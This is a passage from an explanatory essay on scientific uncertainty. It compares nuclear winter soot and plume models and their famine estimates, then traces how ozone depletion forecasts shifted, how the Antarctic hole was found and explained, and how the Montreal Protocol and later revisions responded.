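| Total fuel burned | About 410 Tg | About 3.7 Tg | Varied with the case |
| Soot per tonne of fuel | 0.02 tonnes | 1 tonne, as an upper bound | Not needed, because the team set the total |
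| Soot produced | 8.2 Tg, or 6.6 Tg after early rain | 3.7 Tg | 5 Tg |
| Where the soot went | All that survived the rain reached the upper troposphere or higher | Nearly all stayed below 12 km | Low with little fuel, high with a lot |

The Los Alamos figure for total fuel is inferred from the team's reply, in which they explained that they converted all the fuel to soot to get an upper bound. If 3.7 Tg of soot came from 3.7 Tg of fuel, their fires burned less than a hundredth of the fuel in Toon's estimate but produced 50 times as much soot per tonne. These differences largely cancel, so the teams' soot totals are similar.

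A fire's heat comes from its fuel, so a fire with a hundredth of the fuel has far less power to lift its smoke, however much soot the modellers add to it. In one Los Alamos run, only 0.2 Tg of the 3.2 Tg of soot produced, about 6 percent, reached the stratosphere. The usual 5 Tg injection is 25 times as large as that 0.2 Tg, although it starts slightly lower. The difference in soot produced accounts for a factor of about 1.6, and the difference in how high the soot rose accounts for the remaining factor of about 16.

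Fuel loading affects both the amount of soot and the share that rises, although the soot formula treats fuel loading and height as separate factors. An error in fuel loading therefore changes the estimate more than an equal error in, say, the number of fires. Above some fuel loading, which one rule of thumb puts at about 4 grams per square centimetre, the fires may merge into a firestorm, and the estimate can then change abruptly.

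Toon's paper cites a survey of Indian office buildings that found 1.9 grams of fuel per square centimetre on each floor, about the same as in Britain. This counts against the idea that concrete buildings contain little to burn, since most of the fuel is in the contents. But it also makes Toon's estimate of 35 grams per square centimetre look high. Office contents alone would reach it only if 18-storey buildings covered all the ground, including the streets. If five-storey buildings covered half the ground in a crowded South Asian district, their contents would provide a little under 5 grams per square centimetre. That rough figure leaves out vehicles, fuel tanks and timber, and it ignores how much would burn under collapsed concrete. It is well above the figure for the Atlanta suburb, well below Toon's estimate and close to the firestorm threshold.

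The models therefore disagree partly about how much fuel Indian cities contain, which people could measure. They also differ in structure. Even with plenty of fuel, the Los Alamos model kept the smoke low in the atmosphere and the Livermore model did not, and surveying the cities would not explain that difference.

### Larger wars and famine

Los Alamos simulated only 15-kiloton weapons, so its result does not transfer easily to a war between the United States and Russia. In 2008, Toon, Robock and Turco assumed 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, each burning about 87 km², and estimated that the fires would produce 180 Tg of soot. Wider fires tend to send smoke higher. Even if only 6 percent of that soot reached the stratosphere, as in the Los Alamos run, that would be about 11 Tg, twice the usual figure for a war between India and Pakistan. This calculation uses the group's high fuel estimates,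 so it supports caution about dismissing nuclear winter but should not be read as a forecast.

The best-known estimates of deaths depend on the same soot figures. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Xia and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate world food production after soot injections of 5 to 150 Tg. They estimated that if countries stopped trading food, 5 Tg would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year, and 150 Tg would leave more than 5 billion. News reports often quoted the paper's finding that famine after a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people. That figure assumes at least 37 Tg of soot, from hundreds of weapons much larger than the Hiroshima bomb.

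These estimates, like the skin cancer estimates described earlier, apply only if the soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Someone who accepts the Los Alamos plume simulation could agree with every step in the crop model and still expect almost no famine from the smoke of 100 small bombs.

### The National Academies report

The 2025 National Academies report reviewed the whole chain but included no new modelling. It proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. These assume that countries would use about half their weapons, because they would want to keep some in reserve. The committee also expected military planners to favour targets outside cities. The Rutgers group had assumed that every bomb would hit a crowded district, so choosing other targets could reduce the soot even if the group is right about fires.

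The committee's largest doubts about the physical links concerned fires and their emissions. It judged that researchers know less about fuel in cities than in forests, and that they have poor estimates of how much black carbon and organic particles a burning city would emit. The mixture affects how strongly the smoke absorbs light, how high it rises and how long it lasts, but most studies have counted only the black carbon.

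The National Academies report criticizes methods on both sides of the dispute. It recommends that researchers stop using simple assumptions about how high smoke enters the atmosphere, which the Rutgers group had relied on. It also finds that most plume models lack the needed moisture, cloud physics and removal of smoke by rain, which was the main weakness of the Los Alamos simulation. It concludes that reasonable assumptions can lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario".

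Its main proposal was a series of model intercomparisons, in which several teams run their own models on the same inputs to find out why their results differ. Climate scientists already do this for global warming. In the committee's plan, researchers studying one link would pass an agreed lower and upper bound to those studying the next. Climate modellers could then test their models across that range without first settling how cities burn. The obvious first exercise would be to give the Los Alamos and Livermore plume models the same city, fuel and weather. If one model still kept the smoke low and the other did not, the teams could add moisture to the first, or remove it from the second, and see whether the difference disappeared.

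The 2019 Los Alamos reply also called for work on "critical gaps" before anyone could meaningfully assess the probability of a global nuclear winter. So the two sides agree on much of what still needs research, though they expect different results.

A United Nations panel of scientists is preparing a new international assessment, due in 2027. Pugwash, an organization that brings scientists together to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons, published a collection of papers, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), after a June 2026 workshop in Stockholm on how such findings could inform policy.

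Toon responded to the National Academies report in a lecture at Stanford University in October 2026, summarised in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He welcomed its call for research and listed measurements that could narrow the uncertainties. Satellites can now measure the types and volumes of buildings around the world, which would improve the estimates of fuel. Aircraft data on wildfires could show how smoke rises. Researchers could also measure the smoke from burning buildings, which he said no one has done. He added that no US federal agency had yet developed a research programme for this work.

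## Why did ozone forecasts swing and then miss the Antarctic hole?

Ozone researchers could test more of the steps behind their forecasts than nuclear winter researchers could. They had rough figures for industrial emissions of CFC gases, they could run the chemical reactions in a laboratory, and they could send instruments through the stratosphere on balloons. Their forecasts still swung widely. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual global loss of ozone at about 7 percent. It raised the figure to 16.5 percent in 1979 and lowered it to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. In 1985, three British scientists reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had already fallen by as much as 30 percent, which no model had predicted.

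### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Molina and Rowland proposed in 1974 that this chlorine would destroy ozone (O₃) through a pair of reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The ClO then loses its oxygen to a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to react again. Together the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. Cicerone's *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion* gives the example of a cycle that repeats 10,000 times before something interrupts it, so that one part per billion of a gas can control the amount of another gas that is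 10,000 times as abundant.

Free oxygen atoms are common only at high altitudes, so models predicted the worst ozone loss about 40 km up. By 1985 they projected that if emissions stayed at the 1980 rate, ozone at that height would eventually fall by 60 to 80 percent. But total ozone overhead would fall by less than 10 percent, because most ozone lies much lower.

At any moment, most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is harmless because other gases bind it into inactive compounds. Methane turns chlorine atoms into hydrogen chloride (HCl), and nitrogen dioxide combines with chlorine monoxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of the water molecule, frees the chlorine from hydrogen chloride. To forecast ozone loss, modellers had to work out what share of the chlorine would be active, which depended on more than 100 reactions.

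### Why the forecasts moved

Each of the Academy's estimates assumes that industry keeps releasing CFCs at the same yearly rate, and gives the loss once ozone has stopped changing, which takes a very long time. According to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, the 1976 report projected that ozone would fall by about 0.1 percent a year at first, with a total decline of 3.5 percent after 50 years, only half of the eventual loss.

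The table shows the main forecasts. The last row comes from an international assessment, and the others come from the Academy's reports.

| Year | Emissions held at | Eventual ozone loss | Stated range | Livermore model, with 1974 emissions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1973 rate | About 7% | 2–20% | 7% (in 1977) |
| 1979 | Late-1970s rate | 16.5% | 5–28% | 19% |
| 1982 | 1975 rate | Perhaps 6% | None with this figure | 5% (in 1981) |
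| 1984 | 1980 rate | 2–4% | The same 2–4% | 4% |
| 1985 | 1980 rate | 5–9% | Roughly a factor of 4 | 7% |

Sources differ slightly on the first figure, which Jacobs (1980) gives as 7.5 percent in *New assessments of ozone depletion*. The 1982 figure comes from Cicerone's paper, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982). The Council did not review the appendices.

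The last column shows the effect of changes in the science alone. Nearly every year from 1974, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory recalculated the same emissions case with the latest chemistry. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the 1985 assessment, reports the results. They swing as widely as the official forecasts, so changing emissions cannot explain most of the swings in those forecasts.

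Livermore's forecast of ozone loss was 14 percent in 1975, and it halved by 1977 after modellers added chlorine nitrate. This compound forms when chlorine monoxide binds to nitrogen dioxide, and it holds much of the chlorine monoxide, which can't destroy ozone while bound.

The rise to 19 percent came from hydroxyl. Chemists remeasured the reaction

HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

and found it much faster than they had thought, which meant that the stratosphere contained more hydroxyl. Extra hydroxyl increases the damage from CFCs in two ways. It frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, and it converts nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, which leaves less nitrogen dioxide to bind the chlorine monoxide.

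Between 1979 and 1981, new measurements lowered the forecast ozone loss to about 6 percent. Cicerone lists five, including findings that hydroxyl reacts faster with nitric acid and with hydrogen peroxide than previously thought. With the new values, models calculated less hydroxyl below 30 km. They also calculated chlorine monoxide levels closer to what balloons had measured at those heights, which gave scientists a good reason to accept the lower forecast.

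The Livermore group also recalculated the effect of a large fleet of supersonic aircraft, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone in a similar cycle. The predicted change in ozone went from a 10 percent loss in 1974 to a 4 percent gain in 1978 and back to a 7 percent loss in 1981. After 1977, whenever the forecast for CFCs got worse, the one for aircraft usually got better. Hydroxyl explains this too, because it deactivates nitrogen oxides but activates chlorine. Both forecasts depended heavily on the amount of hydroxyl between 20 and 30 km, which nobody had measured adequately.

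The 1984 forecast of 2 to 4 percent was lower partly because emissions were lower. The *Electronic Supplementary Material* to a 2008 paper by the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and two colleagues explains that CFC production had dropped sharply by 1976, after consumers boycotted aerosol sprays and some firms switched to substitutes. The forecast also used chemistry in which ozone was less sensitive to chlorine.

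By then, modellers were also studying the effect of other gases. Methane binds chlorine, and carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. One set of Livermore runs in 1985 shows how much this mattered:

| Assumption | Chlorine at 8 parts per billion | Chlorine at 15 parts per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine only | 5.7% loss | 12.4% loss |
| Twice the methane, 20% more nitrous oxide | 2.8% loss | 7.2% loss |
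| The same, with twice the carbon dioxide | 0.2% gain | 4.6% loss |

At the lower chlorine level, ozone could rise or fall depending on the other gases. Johnston and colleagues expected that future trends in these gases would probably become the largest source of uncertainty as the models improved.

### Were the error ranges wide enough?

The 1976 range of 2 to 20 percent contains nearly all the later figures in the table. The 1979 range of 5 to 28 percent contains fewer of them, although the National Research Council's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Halocarbons* (1979) devoted two appendices to uncertainty. According to the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980), the models gave 18.6 percent, and the Council's panel lowered this to its main figure of 16.5 percent to allow for other effects, such as the possible destruction of some CFCs before they reach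 the stratosphere. The panel gave its range with 95 percent confidence, as NASA did for its range of 7.5 to 29.8 percent.

Within about three years, NASA's range was above Cicerone's estimate of perhaps 6 percent. By 1984, the Academy's own estimate had fallen below the 1979 range. Lower emissions cannot fully explain that drop, because the Livermore model gave 4 percent that year even with emissions at the 1974 rate.

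An error range should contain the true value, so a later estimate may fall outside it because that estimate is wrong. The 1985 figures did return to the Academy's 1979 range. But if 2 to 4 percent was a reasonable estimate in 1984, the 1979 panel was too quick to treat such values as very unlikely.

Johnston and colleagues found one reason. Chemists know reaction rates best at room temperature, but the relevant reactions take place at around −43 °C. The 1979 analysis left out the uncertainty in how each rate changes with temperature, and its combined uncertainty for 20 reactions was a factor of 1.72 at two standard deviations (about 95 percent confidence). The 1985 panel included this temperature uncertainty and combined the errors on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier soot example. It found a factor of 1.84 from only nine reactions at one standard deviation, which is equivalent to 1.84²,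 or about 3.4, at two.

This error concerned parameters. Adding chlorine nitrate had changed the models' structure, and that might not be the last such change. A British government report made a similar criticism in 1979. According to the European Commission, British models gave ozone losses of 11 to 16 percent, close to the American figures, but the British authors did not find this reassuring. They thought the atmosphere was too complex for models that treated it as a single column of air, as most of the American ones did, and doubted that any single global figure was meaningful.

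Measurements of the ozone layer could not yet show whether the models were right. The American models implied that CFCs had already reduced global ozone by about 2 percent, but American scientists thought they could not detect a loss smaller than 5 percent. Ozone in the Northern Hemisphere had risen since 1963, and nobody knew why. Scientists had also not yet detected chlorine nitrate or several other compounds in the stratosphere, though the forecasts depended on them.

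In 1985 Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass of NASA tried a new way to use the available measurements. They ran a model 329 times, drawing reaction rates at random from their ranges of uncertainty. With 1985 emissions, the average ozone loss was 6.2 percent and the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. They then kept only the runs that matched measurements of three gases at a height of 25 km. The 125 remaining runs had an average loss of 3.0 percent and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, though these figures were for 1980 emissions, which were slightly different.

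Johnston and colleagues recommended the method as a top priority. They thought it might reduce the uncertainty from reaction rates to a factor of two, and they allowed another factor of two for the movement of air, giving a factor of four overall. This did not cover reactions missing from the model, which screening cannot add because it only rejects bad values for reactions already included. Johnston and colleagues acknowledged that uncertainty from unknown factors "cannot be quantified".

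### The Antarctic hole

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, where one of his jobs was to transfer a backlog of handwritten ozone readings to a computer. According to Harrison and Shallcross (2014), in *A hole in the sky*, the backlog happened to include most of the 1970s, the decade when ozone began to decline. They describe how Shanklin prepared a graph for an open day in 1983 to show that ozone levels were no different from 20 years earlier. The overall levels did look the same, but he noticed that the spring values were falling from year to year. He and his colleagues Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner checked the pattern and published it in 1985, suggesting CFCs as the probable cause.

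Ozone overhead was 5 to 30 percent lower than in 1957 to 1973, depending on the season. One of the best models of the time gave a loss of 2 to 3 percent at the South Pole. The 1985 assessment was nearly finished, and Johnston and colleagues wrote that it was too early to do more than note the paper "with great interest".

The loss soon grew. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1988 report by an international panel, Watson, Albritton and colleagues wrote that spring losses had reached more than 50 percent of total ozone and 95 percent of the ozone between 15 and 20 km altitude. Models had predicted the heaviest losses about 20 km higher. Molina and Rowland's cycle could not have caused the losses at the lower altitudes, because there are too few free oxygen atoms there for its second reaction.

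The explanation begins in winter, when strong winds circle the Antarctic and isolate the air inside. In the dark, this air cools to about −80 °C or below, and thin clouds of nitric acid and water form in the stratosphere. A reaction that hardly happens between gases runs quickly on the surface of the cloud particles:

ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The two compounds that normally keep chlorine inactive react with each other, releasing chlorine gas and forming nitric acid. The acid stays in the cloud particles, so there is little nitrogen dioxide in the air to make new chlorine nitrate. When the Sun returns in spring, even weak light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide. Pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules then combine, and sunlight breaks up the product and frees the chlorine. This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, so it works at 15 to 20 km. Adding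 chlorine nitrate to the models in the 1970s had halved the forecast ozone loss because the compound protects ozone in most of the stratosphere, but in the Antarctic winter it contributes to the hole.

The models omitted the surface reaction, but scientists already knew about it. Johnston and colleagues listed it in 1985 among several reactions that were very slow in gases and "quite rapid" on the walls of laboratory equipment. They thought it might also happen on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, but considered the evidence too weak to include it in the forecasts. Because the omission was known, modellers could have made a separate, pessimistic calculation with the reaction running fast. This could have shown that the stated ranges depended on leaving the reaction out, though it would not have predicted a hole over Antarctica, which also required the polar clouds.

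In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed that this reaction on polar clouds had caused the hole. Solomon and Wuebbles had both served on the 1985 panel.

### The satellite readings

The American satellite Nimbus-7 had been measuring ozone over the whole globe since 1978. NASA's software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, because nobody had ever seen a reliable reading that low. It kept the flagged values, contrary to the popular story that NASA missed the hole because its computers threw away the low readings over Antarctica as errors.

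In 1984 the NASA team noticed that many of the previous October's flags were clustered over Antarctica. They compared the satellite readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported normal ozone for the same period. The ground readings later turned out to be wrong, but the disagreement made the team suspect the satellite instrument. They were still investigating when the British paper appeared. In 1986 they published the satellite data, which confirmed the loss and showed that it covered the whole continent. The flag did less harm than the story suggests, although the British group still published first, using only one type of ground instrument and with no view of the surrounding region.

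People sometimes confuse this episode with a separate problem that made the same satellite's readings too low everywhere. The plate that diffused sunlight for both of its ozone instruments gradually deteriorated. Some scientists underestimated the deterioration and reported that global ozone was falling by about 1 percent a year. Watson and colleagues corrected the satellite data against ground stations and found a fall of only 2 to 3 percent over the seven years from 1978 to 1985, part of which came from the Sun's normal cycle. The satellite record had at first caused too much alarm about ozone in the rest of the world, even though it had caused too little about Antarctica.

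### The 1987 flights

Scientists proposed three explanations for the hole, and each implied different air inside it. If chlorine had destroyed the ozone, the air would contain a lot of chlorine monoxide and low levels of nitrogen oxides. If a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides that destroyed the ozone, levels of nitrogen oxides would be high. If winds had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below, the air would contain gases that are common near the ground.

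In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners flew two aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile to find out what caused the hole. One was an ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, which could fly into the hole at about 18 km. Inside the isolated polar air, James Anderson's group from Harvard University measured more than 100 times as much chlorine monoxide as normal. Other instruments detected only small amounts of nitrogen oxides, and the levels of long-lived gases showed that the air had sunk during the winter, not risen.

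The most persuasive evidence was that the chlorine was there before the ozone disappeared. On the flights in late August, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the aircraft entered the polar air, but ozone was still almost the same on both sides of the boundary. By mid-September, ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, and the two records looked like mirror images even in small details. In 1988 Watson and colleagues concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible.

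### Did research lead away from the truth?

Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster introduced the term negative learning for cases in which new information moves scientific beliefs away from the answer that later proves right. Ozone was one of their main examples. *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008), by Paul Crutzen and Oppenheimer, makes the related argument that learning is most likely to mislead policymakers when scientists combine few observations with a simplified model of a complex system.

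Oppenheimer's group used a simulation of global warming to show how this can happen. The simulated climate included a feedback that strengthened the warming once it passed 1 °C, but the model used by an imaginary observer did not. Every decade the observer saw the correct temperature and updated an estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without the feedback in the model, the observer attributed the extra warming to higher sensitivity. When the true sensitivity was 1.5, 3 or 5 °C, the accurate data made the observer more and more confident in a range that was too high.

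It is hard to say whether the ozone forecasts followed this pattern. They assumed constant CFC emissions, but governments cut emissions under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, so nobody will ever observe the loss they predicted. The closest available test is to compare the models with the loss that had already occurred by then. Watson and colleagues report that, for the northern mid-latitudes in winter, models gave a decrease of 0.8 to 2.0 percent between 1969 and 1986, while ground stations measured 2.3 to 6.2 percent. The supplement to the 2008 paper attributes part of the difference to surface reactions, which also matter outside the polar regions.

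If models of that generation underestimated the loss so far, they probably underestimated the eventual loss too. The revisions between 1979 and 1984 would then have moved the forecast in the wrong direction, even though most of the new reaction rates were more accurate. The old rates had raised the predicted loss and the missing surface reactions had lowered it, so correcting only the rates increased the overall error.

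That description fits those five years better than the whole history. The forecast rose between 1976 and 1979 and again in 1985, before anyone had added the surface reactions to the models. The 1979 figure may have been closer to the truth than the 1984 one, but only by luck, since its model also lacked those reactions. Over the same history, scientists grew steadily more confident, correctly, that CFCs destroy ozone. Cicerone noted in 1982 that this hypothesis had survived more than seven years of re-examination, while the predicted size of the effect kept changing.

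The Antarctic hole is a poor example of negative learning, because no one had correctly forecast it and so research could not have led anyone to abandon a correct forecast. Models that included latitude had even begun to show larger losses near the poles than elsewhere, though these were much smaller than the hole and had a different cause. Better measurements of the reactions already in those models would not have revealed the hole. The British group found it because the Survey had kept measuring ozone at the same place since 1957.

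## How did governments act on ozone while the numbers were moving?

Governments acted on ozone while the forecasts were still changing. The table lists their main decisions and the state of the science at the time.

| Date | Decision | What scientists had found |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in nearly all aerosol sprays | Forecast of about 7% eventual loss |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: countries agree to cooperate on research, with no limits on CFCs | Forecast of 2–4%; nobody had yet published the Antarctic hole |
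| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: countries agree to freeze the main CFCs, then halve them by 1999 | Forecast of 5–9%; cause of the hole in dispute |
| June 1990 | London: countries agree to end the main CFCs by 2000 | Strong evidence that chlorine caused the hole; winter losses over northern mid-latitudes |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen: rich countries bring the date forward to 1996 | Mid-latitude losses in spring and summer too |

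The strictness of the controls did not follow the size of the forecast. The highest forecast, made in 1979, was a 16.5 percent loss of ozone, and governments did very little in response. The European Community capped its CFC production capacity well above what its factories were producing. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration and foam, then let the proposal lapse as the forecasts fell. World CFC production had dropped after the 1974 warning, but by the mid-1980s it was climbing back towards its old peak.

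At Vienna, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted every country to ban CFC aerosols, which they had mostly done already. The European Community wanted every country to cap production capacity, as it had. They settled for a treaty that set no limits on CFCs and a promise to keep negotiating.

### What negotiators knew on the day

Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. On the same day, the ER-2 research aircraft flew inside the ozone hole and recorded one of the mirror-image traces of chlorine monoxide and ozone described in the previous section. NASA announced its first results two weeks later. The following March, the international panel reported that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the hole.

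The negotiators knew that CFCs were building up in the air, that chlorine destroys ozone in the laboratory, and that the hole was real. But scientists had not agreed on what caused the hole, and nobody had shown a statistically reliable fall in ozone outside Antarctica. The first analysis to show one came from the same panel, which NASA and its partners had formed in October 1986. According to Watson and colleagues, the panel re-analysed nearly all the ground and satellite data rather than only reviewing published papers.

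The World Meteorological Organization's international review, *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), describes the scientific basis of the Montreal Protocol as a "theoretical prediction" of substantial ozone loss if CFCs continued to grow. The models behind that prediction left out the reactions on polar clouds. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the talks did not rest on the Antarctic ozone hole because it was still uncertain whether CFCs had caused it. The hole had alarmed the public, however, and may have made governments readier to sign.

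### Why industry changed its position

CFC producers had argued since the 1970s that governments should not regulate on the basis of an unproven theory, and they could cite the lower forecasts of ozone loss from 1976 and the early 1980s as a reason to wait for more research. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer, began looking for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped most of that work around 1980, as regulation came to seem less likely.

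In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, announced its support for an international limit on the growth of CFCs. The forecasts for constant emissions had not become much worse, but sales were growing again, and the models all projected that continued growth would eventually cause large ozone losses. An environmental group had also sued the EPA, so American firms expected new rules at home, and a treaty would bind their European competitors too.

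Substitutes gave producers another reason to support regulation. DuPont said it could have them ready in about five years, but they would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still on sale. A company that could make substitutes might therefore do better under a rule that applied to everyone.

These reasons explain why producers accepted limits, but not why they accepted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The international panel announced its findings on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. The timing suggests that the new evidence led DuPont to change its position, though the decision was easier because the company expected to sell the replacements.

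Fifteen CFC producers then sponsored a study of the substitutes by more than 50 scientists, and the 1989 assessment drew on its results. Some substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), contain chlorine, but hydroxyl destroys most of the HCFCs released before they leave the lower atmosphere. WMO estimated that a kilogram of HCFC-22 would eventually destroy only 4 to 6 percent as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and destroy essentially no ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to cut HFCs, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023.

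### A treaty that countries could revise

The 1987 controls were too weak to stop chlorine from rising. CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years, so halving emissions only slows the build-up. The WMO estimated that even if every country complied, chlorine would at least double, and might triple, during the next century.

However, Article 6 of the Protocol required members to assess the controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to "convene appropriate panels of experts" (quoted in WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 1998). UNEP set up four panels in October 1988. Scientists wrote the first assessment between January and June 1989, reviewed it in July and presented it to a working group of governments at the end of August. Ten months later, countries agreed in London to phase out the main CFCs.

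Countries could also tighten the controls without negotiating a new treaty. Under the Protocol's adjustment procedure, they can change the limits and deadlines for any gas already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a large enough majority can decide. The change binds every member after about six months. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London and Copenhagen meetings used both procedures.

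In the 1970s, the US Academy, NASA and the British government each published their own forecasts, and a government could prefer whichever suited it. From the 1980s, scientists from many countries increasingly worked on joint assessments, so negotiators argued about how to respond to one set of findings rather than whose findings to use. Working jointly did not make the forecasts more accurate, and a joint assessment could repeat a shared mistake, as the 1985 one did by leaving out the surface reactions.

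The 1989 assessment compared possible futures under several policies that governments could choose for CFCs and halons. Halons are bromine gases used in fire extinguishers.

| Policy | Chlorine in 2060 (parts per billion) | Ozone loss, 1980–2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1985 production | 9.2 | 8–12% at high latitudes in late winter |
| Cut by 50% | 7.2 | 5–8% at high latitudes in late winter |
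| Cut by 95%, with HCFCs replacing some CFCs | 5.4 | 2–4% at mid-latitudes |
| Cut by 95% without HCFC substitutes, and hold two chlorine solvents steady | 3.6 | Up to 4% at high latitudes |
| End all of these gases, including HCFC-22, by 2000 | 1.9 | Not calculated |

The ozone losses in the last column were the least reliable figures, because the models behind them left out both the polar clouds and the cooling effect of carbon dioxide. The chlorine figures were much more reliable, because they depend mainly on how much gas industry releases and how long the gas lasts.

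Negotiators could learn much of what they needed from the chlorine column alone. The Antarctic hole had begun to form when chlorine was at about 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, and by 1989 the level was about 3. Of the five policies, only a complete phase-out would bring it back below 2. Anyone who accepted that chlorine caused the hole could reach this conclusion without trusting any forecast of global ozone loss, because it relied only on one observation and the best-understood step in the causal chain.

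### The world avoided

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of what would have happened without controls on ozone-depleting gases. They assumed production of these gases would have grown by 3 percent a year, and used a model in which chemistry, winds and temperature affect one another.

The simulated world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Polar losses lasted all year instead of only in spring. In the 2050s, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere fell to nearly zero within about five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

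The 67 percent figure does not show that the forecasts of the 1970s were far too low, because the later model used different assumptions. The earlier forecasts held emissions constant, while the later model assumed growth of 3 percent a year, which multiplies production about tenfold between 1987 and 2065. The later model also included surface reactions. Its growth rate is an economic assumption that atmospheric measurements cannot test. Even without a treaty, growth might have been slower if some countries had restricted CFCs or companies had found cheaper chemicals.

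Nobody can compare the early forecasts with what happened, because governments cut the emissions that the forecasts assumed. As plain predictions of future loss, the ozone warnings were reflexive, meaning that publishing them changed the chance that they would come true, and they failed partly because people acted on them. As estimates of the loss that would occur under the assumed emissions, they remain neither confirmed nor refuted. Given the cuts, we would expect a small loss today whether the warnings were sound or exaggerated.

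Scientists can still test parts of the chain by giving models the emissions that really occurred. The 1998 assessment reported two successful tests of this kind. Total chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked at about 3.7 parts per billion between 1992 and 1994 and then began to fall, as the 1994 assessment had forecast. Ozone about 40 km up had been declining by as much as 7 percent per decade, which agreed well with models that used the measured build-up of chlorine. Models based on Molina and Rowland's cycle had always predicted the worst losses at this height, so the agreement was direct evidence for their original mechanism.

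The 1994 assessment used a simpler method, which did worse. It extended the 1980s trend in a straight line, implying an ozone loss of 7.6 percent over northern mid-latitudes in winter and spring by the mid-1990s. The measured loss was about 5.4 percent.

These comparisons support the model for the real atmosphere, where chlorine stayed below 4 parts per billion. They give weaker support to Newman's simulation, in which chlorine rose to many times that level. The direction of the simulation's result is hardly in doubt, but the figure of 67 percent is much less certain.

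### How far has the ozone layer recovered?

Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The standard dates for recovery, meaning a return to 1980 ozone levels, still come from the 2022 assessment because the full 2026 assessment is not due until the end of the year (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). If current policies continue, ozone is expected to recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

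The last two Antarctic seasons show why a single year is poor evidence of a trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tonnes for 1990 to 2010. NOAA (2026) reported in November that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. Unusually weak weather systems had allowed the cold polar air to cover a larger region. Newman estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

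In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues used fingerprinting to separate the effects of chemistry from those of weather. They used climate simulations to find the pattern of ozone change, by height and month, that falling levels of CFCs and similar gases should produce. They also worked out how much similar change natural variability could cause. Then they searched satellite records since 2005 for the pattern. By 2018, the pattern in the records was strong enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the decline in these gases was the main cause of the Antarctic recovery. The pattern still comes from models, but unlike the world-avoided simulation, this method compares the model results with measurements.

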